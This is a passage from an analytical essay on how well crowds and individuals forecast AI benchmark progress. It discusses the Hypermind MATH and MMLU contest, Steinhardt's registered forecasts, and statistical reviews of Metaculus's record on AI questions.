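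If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 between hits requires an error correlation of nearly 0.7, because two forecasts can err in the same direction while both outcomes still land inside their ranges. Correlated errors weaken tests of bias even more. At the same error correlation, two outcomes are much more likely than independent ones to fall on the same side of their medians, so a count of outcomes above the median from 20 questions would be worth only about two independent questions. Ten results in a row above the median were strong evidence of bias when Ben's questions were independent, but they would be much weaker evidence if all ten came from one year of unexpectedly fast AI progress.

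Metaculus gives some tournament questions less weight when they are highly correlated with others. This stops one event from deciding the ranking but adds no new information. Questions about different years and different kinds of task help more than extra questions about the same advance. But four questions about the best score on one benchmark in four successive years are also closely related, since a jump in the first year raises the record for all the later ones.

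### Which questions get into the record

People usually judge forecasters after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this favours worse forecasters. They simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who uses the same information but always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the ideal forecaster's was 0.64. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

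If you judge forecasters only on the benchmarks where AI scores rose fastest, the forecasters who look skilled will include people who always predict enormous gains. You can avoid this by choosing questions based on the forecast, such as every question where the crowd's median was at least five times the best score at the time, because you can make that list before knowing any results.

When questions ask for a date, scoring only the resolved ones can select for early outcomes. Suppose a crowd forecasts when AI will reach 80% on each of 20 benchmarks. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and each gives a 25% chance of this happening by today. About five questions will have resolved, all in the earliest quarter of the crowd's distributions. Judged on those alone, the crowd will seem to have badly underestimated progress, because the slower benchmarks are left out. A fair score would also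 include the 15 or so unresolved questions, giving the crowd credit for the probability it put on "not yet".

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a similar fault. Metaculus's example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve early only as a yes, so without a correction, a forecaster could gain by answering close to 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore averages the score over the whole period up to the planned closing date, with a score of zero for any time after an early resolution.

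A question about the best score on a fixed date avoids this, but it may never resolve, because the maintainers might withdraw the benchmark or laboratories might stop reporting results on it. If laboratories stop reporting results on benchmarks that their systems have nearly solved, many of the questions where scores rose fastest will be missing from the record, which will make progress look slower than it was.

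A crowd's score also depends on when its forecast is recorded. Suppose the median forecast is 30% when a three-year question opens, climbs steadily to 68% by the time it closes, and the result is 70%. The crowd's error is 40 points at the start, 2 points at the close, and 21 points averaged over time. Metaculus averages its scores over time because this rewards forecasters for keeping their answers up to date. That suits readers who want a current number, but Steinhardt had to decide in 2021 what to believe about 2025. For him, the relevant score is that of the forecast he saw, compared with the scores of other forecasts made equally far ahead.

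Finally, the people who write forecasting questions tend to choose hard benchmarks, because there is little demand for forecasts of tests that AI has almost passed. Some of these benchmarks have low scores because the task is difficult, and others because hardly anyone has worked on them yet. Scores on the second kind can rise quickly once laboratories take an interest. Forecasters knew how new those benchmarks were, so underestimating them still counts against the crowd. But a record based mostly on hard benchmarks is a limited guide to the crowd's accuracy on other questions. A crowd that was usually 15 points too low on benchmarks starting near 10% can't be 15 points too low on one that already stands at 92%, because the score can rise by only 8 more points.

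### A record of both forecasts

A crowd's track record doesn't directly settle whether someone in Steinhardt's position should defer to the crowd, because the record doesn't measure that person's own errors. Comparing the two requires pairs of forecasts of the same quantity, in which the individual and the crowd each give a full distribution on the same day, under the same resolution rules, and before seeing the other's. Many tournament questions on Metaculus hide the crowd's forecast at first, so an individual can record an independent one.

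The interesting questions are those where one side's 90% range excludes the other's median. By the reasoning of Lerch and colleagues, selecting these questions is legitimate because the choice depends only on the forecasts, but judging calibration on them alone would be a mistake. If two forecasters are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, with independent errors, their 90% ranges will contain only about 73% of the outcomes on these questions, because a large gap is more likely when at least one of them has made a large error. A scorer should measure coverage on all the questions and use the disagreements to see which side tended to be closer.

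Such disagreements also take a long time to accumulate. If the errors are independent, disagreements occur on about a quarter of questions, so collecting 20 would take about 80 questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, disagreements occur on only about 7% of questions, and collecting 20 would take roughly 300. Even 20 disagreements might not show which forecaster is better. Suppose you conclude that the crowd is better if it is closer in at least 14 of the 20. You would reach that conclusion about 61% of the time if the crowd is truly closer in 70% of disagreements, and about 6% of the time if the two sides were equally good.

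You can learn more from the same record by using the size of each win. To do this, you subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on every question, then divide the average difference by its standard error. Lerch and colleagues describe this as the Diebold–Mariano test. The subtraction removes much of the variation in how hard the questions were, and near-identical forecasts contribute almost nothing, so the result still depends mostly on the questions where the forecasters disagreed. If the better forecaster's average advantage is half the standard deviation of the differences, about 32 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. If the advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation, you need nearly 200.

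The scorer can also use the same pairs to calculate how an equal mixture of the two distributions would have scored. The scorer should choose the weights and the scoring rule beforehand. Otherwise, the best-looking policy will look best partly because it happened to suit those questions.

Recruiting fifty individuals to forecast the same 20 benchmarks would save time and show how much individuals differ, so a single person's result would no longer stand for everyone's. But all fifty would be compared with the same crowd on the same 20 outcomes, so one unexpected advance could make the crowd look accurate or inaccurate in all fifty comparisons.

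## Paid forecasts of MATH and MMLU, and the individuals who registered their own

In a few cases, an individual and the crowd in the Hypermind contest forecast the same benchmark score, though the comparisons are far from ideal. In 2021, Steinhardt did not write down a distribution of his own, and he described his opinion only after seeing the crowd's forecast. But he registered full forecasts a year later, and Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, published his from the start.

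### The contest and its first results

Entrants forecast what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first was MATH, and the second was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams in 57 subjects. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tests whether a system can still classify small images after someone has altered them to fool it.

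Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four dates, with more money for later ones. The payment rule was close to a proper scoring rule, but entrants were competing for a fixed sum, so they had little reason to help each other. Lifland complained that the question pages contained hardly any discussion, which is partly why Steinhardt could see the crowd's forecasts but not the reasoning behind them.

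The June 2022 results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Crowd's median | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.94 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.44 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.12 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.18 too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell above the crowd's 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, at least two of the four results would fall outside their ranges only about 5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, because both scores came from large language models, so the two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear.

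The best MATH score had nearly reached the crowd's median forecast for 2025 three years early. Steinhardt had thought that median too high, but it was on course to be much too low. His own forecast was even lower, so averaging the two would have been less accurate than adopting the crowd's.

### Was the contest a fair test?

Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the crowd's median of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high, a mild overestimate of progress in mathematics.

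That is a good reason not to read much into the size of a single error. But the crowd's range was still too narrow, because it gave almost no probability to a jump that a single announcement could bring. The commenter who brought up LAMBADA thought even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, because researchers had tried so few models on MATH, though he admitted this was hindsight. Late timing doesn't explain the error on MMLU either, since DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record in March, three months before the deadline.

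A better excuse is the limit that Hypermind's interface placed on the standard deviation, which may account for the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Lifland had written in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated that without the limit, his 90% range for MMLU would have had about a 40% chance of containing the result, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd's. For MATH, he hadn't used all the spread the interface allowed. He would have liked to add a small chance of a much higher score, which the interface didn't permit, but he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile.

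The forecasters may also have been unskilled or made little effort. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, which works out to about $20 each per question. Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* mentions 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, which would lower the average to about $9, too little to get most people to read many machine-learning papers.

Lifland is harder to dismiss because he ranked ninth on Metaculus' overall leaderboard and first on that of INFER, another forecasting platform. But he came only 70th on Hypermind that year, and conceded that his MATH forecast was quite poor. As in the laboratory experiments, his probabilities on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions were about right, but too many numerical results landed in the far tails of his distributions.

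Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The team used a tool that allowed any distribution, so neither the interface nor the pay can explain its errors. In its forecast of the best MATH score in 2026, 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile. The team therefore saw only about a one in four chance of passing that score by 2026, and Google reached it in 2022.

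This forecast was lower than the Hypermind crowd's, which gave about even odds of passing 52% a year earlier. Adjusting the crowd's forecast toward that of the more expensive specialists would have made it less accurate. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the team's may not be independent evidence, but together they make it hard to attribute the crowd's low forecast to the contest alone.

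Lifland gave two reasons for his error that probably apply to the other forecasters too. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew people into working on language models. He had also given too little attention to how quickly scores rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, a system had beaten the human score within about a year and a half. The forecasters could have known both things in 2021, at least in outline, so their error reflects worse on them than a failure to foresee Minerva would.

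### Steinhardt registers his own forecasts

Steinhardt responded by making forecasts he could be held to. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023, and he published the numbers and reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He noted that forecasting a question he might also have to judge was a little awkward.

For MATH, the group approached the question from several directions:

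- **Pace of publication.** Laboratories had been releasing record-setting language models about 1.7 times a year, and the group guessed that major papers on mathematics came out about 1.1 times a year. From these rates Steinhardt estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress.
- **Trend.** The best score had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared. Extending that line gave 85%. Scores on other benchmarks usually slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.
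- **Known improvements.** Minerva took a vote among many attempted solutions, and a better way of choosing among them might add 8 points, or as many as 25. More training on mathematics might add 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. If a large laboratory tried seriously, he expected a gain of about 21 points, which again gave 71%.

He combined these into a median of 71%. After seeing the Metaculus median of 74%, he raised his own to 73%. By the measure used in the advice experiments, he gave the crowd a weight of about two-thirds, well above the usual 0.4 but short of the complete deference of the year before. In his final forecast, he gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and the same chance to one above 90%.

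Hypermind was running a new round at the same time, and its median was 64.1%, ten points below Metaculus's. Metaculus had deliberately copied Hypermind's resolution rules, so the two crowds were answering the same question in the same month. Deciding to trust the crowd doesn't help when two crowds disagree. Steinhardt moved towards Metaculus, which was already closer to his own estimate. Most people favour the closer crowd, but he had a better reason than most because Hypermind's had just been badly wrong.

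On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82%, about the same as Metaculus', and Hypermind's was 72.5%. Here he said publicly that Hypermind's forecast was too low, and he supported this with a calculation. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but on the 19 scientific subjects, out of 57 in total, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A system with Chinchilla's general knowledge and Minerva's science would therefore gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. Combining two existing models would thus give a higher score than Hypermind's crowd expected after another year of progress. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the two models' strengths.

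### The 2023 results

The best eligible MATH score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt judged that he and Metaculus had both been well calibrated, with Metaculus slightly ahead.

Two results are only weak evidence about calibration, as he acknowledged. If the questions were independent, both outcomes would fall in the middle half of a calibrated forecaster's distributions a quarter of the time. For an overconfident forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of outcomes, this would happen about one time in nine. His results are therefore a little more than twice as likely if he was calibrated as if he was overconfident to that degree.

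How accurate Metaculus looks also depends on the date of the forecast, and Steinhardt used the forecasts as they stood in July 2022. The final MATH forecast displayed by Metaculus has a median of 76.3%, with the middle 50% between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual result was just below that range, and the crowd had moved slightly further from the result since July 2022.

Hypermind's crowd did badly on MMLU again. The result was nearly 14 points above the crowd's July median and far outside its distribution. Entrants had until 14 August to update, four weeks after Steinhardt published his calculation. A commenter on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* later pointed out that another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%, so the July median was too low well before GPT-4 came out.

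Steinhardt thought Hypermind deserved a better score than he did on MATH, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the outcome. His median was nearer the result, 3.4 points away compared with 5.5 for Hypermind's July median, but medians alone don't show which forecast was better.

Someone who contributed to both Hypermind and another tournament wasn't surprised by the ranking. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, this participant described Hypermind's traders as less informed, and suspected that showing the current record on the question page had pulled ignorant forecasters' estimates down towards it. The participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A crowd can lose its best-informed members this way on the questions they know most about.

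A reader could have made Hypermind's July 2022 forecasts more accurate overall by correcting for its first-year errors. In that first year, the crowd's medians were too low by an average of 0.58 in log-odds across the four benchmarks. Adding that to the July 2022 medians raises the MMLU forecast from 72.5% to about 82% and cuts its error from 14 points to 4. It also raises the MATH forecast from 64.1% to 76%, but this increases the error slightly, from 5.5 points to 6.5. The correction comes mostly from one very large miss on MATH, the same benchmark where it made the later forecast worse, so a more cautious reader might have applied only part of it.

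### What the written reasoning got right

Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could check whether he had been right for the reasons he gave. The MATH record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which OpenAI researchers adapted GPT-4 to mathematics problems. His rough breakdown of the gain over Minerva was:

| Source of improvement | Points |
|---|---|
| Training on written-out solutions that had reached the right answer | +8 |
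| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More training data overall | +2 |
| Less training on mathematics in particular | −1 |

These guesses add up to 18 points, about one less than the actual rise. He based the 8 points on an earlier experiment in which a similar technique produced the same gain on another mathematics benchmark.

His list from the year before included most of these sources, at roughly the right size. But he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data too. He also assumed that a new system would keep all of Minerva's advantages, but OpenAI used only 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text to adapt GPT-4, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. And he expected better step-by-step reasoning to come from users' prompting, when here it probably came from training. These errors partly cancelled out,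 which is common when a median ends up near the result.

The same paper described the improvement he had thought most promising, a better way of choosing among many attempted solutions. It added about 10 points but didn't count, because the researchers had trained it on data that the question's rules didn't allow. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, at about his 68th percentile instead of his 41st. His forecast would then have been slightly too pessimistic instead of slightly too optimistic, and Metaculus' July median would have been closer to the result than his.

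A few weeks after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Commenters also disagreed about whether that should count for later dates. One who had worked on the human comparison objected that a script can try a thousand possible answers, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving. Another saw nothing in Metaculus' question text that ruled out using code.

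Steinhardt correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger general-purpose models. GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He also expected better prompting to contribute, but it didn't. Suitable methods already existed, though nobody had published an official result with them.

The second round changed his opinion of experts. After the first, he had guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He based this on conversations, not registered forecasts. In one, somebody called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. After 2023, when he also had expert forecasts from a separate tournament, he thought experts could be fairly accurate if they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right. The opinions he remembered from 2021 had been casual, as had his own disbelief at the 52%.

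### How the 52% forecast fared

By June 2023, the best MATH score had already passed the crowd's original median forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

The nearest official figure for mid-2025 comes from a separate question. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best result before 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. The 2021 crowd's forecasts therefore compare with the record like this:

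| Date | Hypermind's median in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

Barnett's question had its own rules, so the last figure may not be exactly what Steinhardt would have accepted, but no plausible difference in the rules would close a gap of 43 points. Metaculus closed its own question about June 2025 on 29 June 2025 and was still listing it as waiting for a result after that. The companion question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was also closed and waiting for a result in November 2025.

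In log-odds, the outcome was about 11 standard deviations above the median if 40% to 60% was a 90% range, and still nearly 5 above if it was only the middle half of the distribution. Widening the range by the factor of 2.4 from the earlier calculations wouldn't have fixed the forecast in either case, because the crowd needed a higher median, or at least a long upper tail.

If Steinhardt's own median had been 25%, as in the running example, keeping it would have left him about 70 points too low. Splitting the difference with the crowd would have left him about 56 points too low, and deferring to it about 43. Deferring would have been the best of the three options, but the forecast would still have been badly wrong. The result was outside the widest combined range in the earlier table, 7% to 81%.

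The crowds did much better once they had seen Minerva. In July 2022, Metaculus' median for MATH in 2025 was 88%, about 7 points below the eventual record. This was a much easier question, because the forecast was for three years ahead instead of four and the best score was already 50% instead of 7%.

### Individual against crowd

In four of these cases, an individual and a crowd clearly disagreed about the same score:

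| Forecaster | Question | Individual | Hypermind crowd | Result | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | probably below 50% even at the top of his range | 52% | at least 94.8% | Crowd |
| Lifland, 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | below the crowd | 52% | at least 94.8% | Crowd |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 64.1% | 69.6% | Steinhardt |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 72.5% | 86.4% | Steinhardt |

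Lifland thought Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd over the first disagreement, given that apparently anyone could enter the contest. His doubt was reasonable, and later events supported it. But a crowd of weak forecasters can still be closer than you are, and doubting the crowd's quality gave Lifland no particular reason to think its forecast was too high.

The table leaves out some smaller differences. Both men also expected lower scores than the crowd did on MMLU in 2021, and the crowd again seems to have been closer. Lifland also expected slower progress than the crowd did on adversarial CIFAR-10, and the first result was indeed below the crowd's median.

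The two-to-two score can't be used to judge whether individuals or crowds forecast better. The first two rows share a single outcome, the last two share a single forecaster, and advances in large language models drove all four results. In every row, whoever forecast the higher score was nearer, so these cases can't distinguish good judgement from optimism. Distinguishing them would require questions on which progress was slow, and adversarial CIFAR-10 is the only question in the contest where the result came in below the forecast.

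The reasons for the disagreements are a little more informative. In 2021, those who thought 52% was too high argued that the problems were hard and existing methods wouldn't solve them, an argument that a new method could overturn. In 2022, Steinhardt argued that Hypermind's 72.5% was too low, starting from scores that two models had already achieved. Someone still had to combine the models' strengths, but no discovery was necessary. It is generally safer to argue that a forecast is too low because the necessary methods already exist than to argue that it is too high because nobody has found them yet.

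Lifland warned in 2022 against updating too strongly on MATH and MMLU. He thought they were more relevant than the average AI question on Metaculus, but not enough to outweigh an earlier analysis, which had found weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd expected more AI progress than occurred.

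## Metaculus's record on AI questions

Charles Dillon wrote the earlier analysis that Lifland thought should outweigh MATH and MMLU. He reviewed the AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 as a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities. Two larger analyses of the platform followed in 2023. Together they cover well over a hundred resolved questions, far more than the Hypermind contest, although some questions appear in more than one analysis.

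### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus has published two kinds of crowd forecast. Most visitors see the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus designed it to move when many people change their minds but not when one person enters an extreme number.

The older Metaculus Prediction, retired in November 2024, gave more weight to users with better records, adjusted for their past calibration and extremized the result. Across all yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction and the Community Prediction were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108, but they differed more on AI questions.

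Metaculus lets forecasters build a distribution from up to five curves with different weights, so they can add a small chance of a much higher score. Lifland wanted to do this on Hypermind but couldn't. If ranges on Metaculus are too narrow, the interface is therefore a less likely explanation than it is on Hypermind.

### Surprises in both directions

Dillon collected 259 questions, of which 64 had resolved. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Sixteen of the resolved questions had numeric answers that bore on the speed or safety of AI development. Eight results suggested faster or less safe progress than the crowd had forecast, and eight suggested the opposite. But only two of the 16 fell inside the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected if the crowd were well calibrated.

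If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer hits would be (1 + 16 + 120)/2¹⁶, or about 0.2%. In the beta-binomial model from earlier, a correlation of 0.1 between hits raises this to about 4%, and a correlation of one third raises it to 18%. A single unexpected advance can't explain the misses, though, because it would have pushed most of them to the same side.

This crowd resembles Ann, who was overconfident but not biased. If its errors followed a bell curve, a hit rate of 2 in 16 would mean that its ranges needed to be 4.3 times as wide. Sixteen questions are too few to determine the exact amount of widening, though. The result is also compatible with a true hit rate as high as 38%, in which case the ranges would need to be only about 1.4 times as wide.

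Both hits were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which people can forecast fairly well by extending a trend. Several of the misses had little to do with AI capabilities. On one question, demand from bitcoin miners had driven up the price of graphics chips. On others, scores didn't rise because apparently nobody had tried the task, or because somebody had met the target but hadn't published in the kind of journal the rules required.

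The crowd's forecasts on yes-or-no questions showed some bias toward yes. Dillon looked at 41 questions that asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. With the crowd's 25th-percentile probabilities, which are more sceptical, that chance rose to 25%.

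The Brier score did not show this. The crowd scored 0.2027, and the expected score for a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities was 0.2032. Forecasts near 50% score about the same whether or not the event happens, so a crowd can be too optimistic on many of them and still have an average score close to the expected one.

Dillon also found the selection problem in date questions. Six of the seven that had resolved did so before the crowd's median date, which on its own suggests that the crowd underestimated progress. He then looked at every date question that the crowd had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of his count. Only four of these eleven questions had resolved, while even the lowest reading of the crowd's probabilities implied nearly six.

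Steinhardt published his post a month after Dillon's analysis. A reader who applied Dillon's record to the MATH forecast would have widened the range a great deal and, if anything, lowered the median. If the crowd's 40% to 60% range was the middle half of its distribution, making it 4.3 times as wide in log-odds would have put the eventual score of 94.8% at about the 86th percentile, inside the forecast's 90% range. But that 90% range would have run from about 2% to 99%, which is too wide to be of much use.

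### The dispute over "near chance"

In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (March 2023), Grilo noted that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 for questions in the AI category on Metaculus' track record page, compared with 0.126 for all questions. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so he wrote that the AI forecasts performed "close to randomly". He added that the weighted forecast did considerably better in the same category, at 0.168.

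Metaculus replied in May with a larger set of questions from four AI-related categories, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numeric. It rescaled the numeric questions so that each ran from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over the time each question was open. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
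| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus objected that the 0.237 figure came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that 0.207 was far better than chance. It also suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

Both sides measured the crowd against 0.25, which isn't a demanding standard. Grilo calculated that about 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions in his data resolved as yes. Someone who always answered 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the 0.237 he had criticised and only about 12% worse than Metaculus' 0.207. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but a forecaster who assumed that proposed developments usually don't happen on time would have scored somewhat better than 0.25.

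Grilo's follow-up, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, reports a Brier score of 0.210 for the Community Prediction on AI questions. Forecasters with very different habits can get that score. Someone who always gives a 54% chance to whatever actually happens, which sounds barely better than guessing, scores about 0.21. So does someone who knows a good deal but is overconfident, answering only 10% or 90% and landing on the right side three times in four. You would want to treat these two forecasters differently, but you can't distinguish them by their average Brier scores.

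The averages also mix early forecasts with late ones. For the 13 AI questions that had a forecast a year before resolution, Grilo reported a Community Prediction score of 0.254 at that point, no better than answering 50%. The weighted forecast scored 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few to show that the weighting caused so large a difference, but the result is a reason not to expect a score of 0.207 from a forecast made years ahead.

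The numeric questions are closer to benchmark forecasts, and the crowd did better on them. Its CRPS was 44% below that of a flat distribution, and when Metaculus resampled the questions, the crowd's score almost never rose to that baseline. The apparent size of this advantage depends partly on how wide a range the question writers allowed.

The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain one on numeric questions, although it had done better on yes-or-no questions. A Metaculus staff member explained in a comment that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the worst numeric AI questions, and that extremizing had made this worse. The plain forecast also did better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily. So sharpening that improves a platform's yes-or-no forecasts can make its ranges worse, and a reader who wants to adjust a crowd's range for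 a benchmark score should start by widening it.

### Benchmarks too low, publications too high

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) separated benchmark scores from other numeric questions, which neither of those analyses did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament in 2019 and offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of papers in various fields of AI, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

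Prieto used the weighted forecast from when each question closed, between about four months and two years before the result. He first checked whether the percentiles of the outcomes were spread evenly across all 69 questions. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of outcomes at or below each percentile and the share expected if the forecasts were calibrated. With 69 independent outcomes, the test rejects calibration if that gap is more than about 16 percentage points. The largest gap in his data was about 13 points, so he found no evidence of bias overall.

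The picture changed when he separated the categories. Progress on benchmarks had been faster than the crowd expected, while hardware and publications had grown more slowly. Economic indicators also came in a little low, but not by enough to rule out chance. His spreadsheet gives the middle half of each forecast, which makes it possible to count where the outcomes fell:

| Category | Questions | Faster than the middle half | Inside it | Slower |
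|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Hardware | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Publications | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |
| Expected if calibrated | 69 | 17 | 35 | 17 |

The total is close to what a calibrated crowd would produce, but all 15 surprises in which progress was faster than forecast were on benchmark questions. The surprises in which progress was slower came mostly from the other categories. The two kinds of error roughly cancelled out, but that depended on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to write. With twice as many benchmark questions, the same forecasters would have looked biased towards predicting slow progress.

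If the benchmark questions were independent, ten or fewer hits out of 32 would come up about 2.5% of the time. They weren't independent, because they covered only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates. Two of the misses were by only 0.01 and 0.02 on their respective scales. The spreadsheet also lists each outcome's percentile, which is sometimes inconsistent with the quartiles. Counting by percentile gives eleven hits instead of ten.

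The forecasts were somewhat overconfident even when pooled. Twelve of the 69 outcomes fell below the 5th percentile, compared with the three or four expected from calibrated forecasts, and three or four fell above the 95th. The 90% ranges therefore contained about 78% of the outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can easily miss this because it is least sensitive at the ends of the distribution. Two of the twelve low outcomes were for a video game whose record score was the lowest value the questions allowed, so the count may overstate the problem slightly.

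### What the misses were like

Most of the benchmark misses were small. For COCO, a test of how well a system finds objects in photographs, the middle half of the forecast for June 2021 ran from 57.3 to 57.6. The result was 58.7, at about the 97th percentile of the forecast. The crowd had expected almost no change, and a new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed. On some other image benchmarks, forecasters seem to have moved their predictions towards the current record as months passed without news, although scores had been rising for years.

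These forecasts had cautious medians and very narrow ranges, whereas the MATH forecast was bold but still too low. Prieto's percentiles show that benchmark forecasts were often too low, but not by how much, because an outcome at the 97th percentile can be one point or forty points above the median, depending on the width of the range.

Forecasters missed on the publication questions because they expected the number of papers on language, vision and reinforcement learning to keep growing exponentially, but growth slowed in all three fields. These misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to nine separate errors.

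The worst misses on hardware were forecasts of graphics chips' performance per dollar. For January 2022, the median forecast was about three times the actual figure because prices had soared. Prieto attributed the rise to supply shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. It would be a mistake to lower every later hardware forecast because of a temporary rise in prices.

Prieto doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress. Several hardware questions relied on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but most of those machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

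### Accuracy, crowd size and horizon

Prieto also scored the forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a flat distribution gets zero. Although the tournament offered prize money, its average score was only 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. If these are base-2 logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the result as a flat distribution would, compared with 4.5 times for all numeric questions.

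A member of Metaculus' staff pointed out that the comparison is a little unfair, because many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on the platform. He also objected to reading much into another of Prieto's results, that about 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats a flat one only two-thirds of the time, because the less likely totals sometimes come up.

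Forecasts weren't more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto suggested that this was already past the point where extra people help. The formula for dependent forecasters supports this, since going from 25 people to 100 adds almost no accuracy when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

He also found no sign that forecasts made further ahead did worse, but his data don't rule out a large effect. His 95% interval was −0.002 to 0.002 points, apparently per day, since the spreadsheet lists horizons in days. A forecast made a year further ahead could therefore score as much as 0.7 points lower, enough to eliminate the average forecast's advantage over a flat distribution. None of the resolved questions had closed much more than two years before the result, so they can't show how well a four-year forecast like the one for MATH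 would do.

### Which record to apply

Grilo sensibly recommended checking Metaculus's record on similar questions. Questions can be similar in many ways, though, so someone who sees a forecast for a benchmark has to choose which past questions to compare it with. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class, and the choice can greatly change the correction to the forecast.

Take the crowd from the running example, with a median of 52% and a 90% range of 30% to 73%. If past outcomes typically landed at the crowd's 74th percentile, a reader can correct for this by treating the 74th percentile of the new forecast as its median. Applying the same method to different parts of Prieto's spreadsheet gives these results:

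| Past questions used | Number | Typical percentile of the outcome | The crowd's 52% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 69 | 43rd | 50% |
| All benchmarks | 32 | 74th | 61% |
| Image benchmarks | 19 | 83rd | 65% |
| Language benchmarks | 11 | 51st | 52% |
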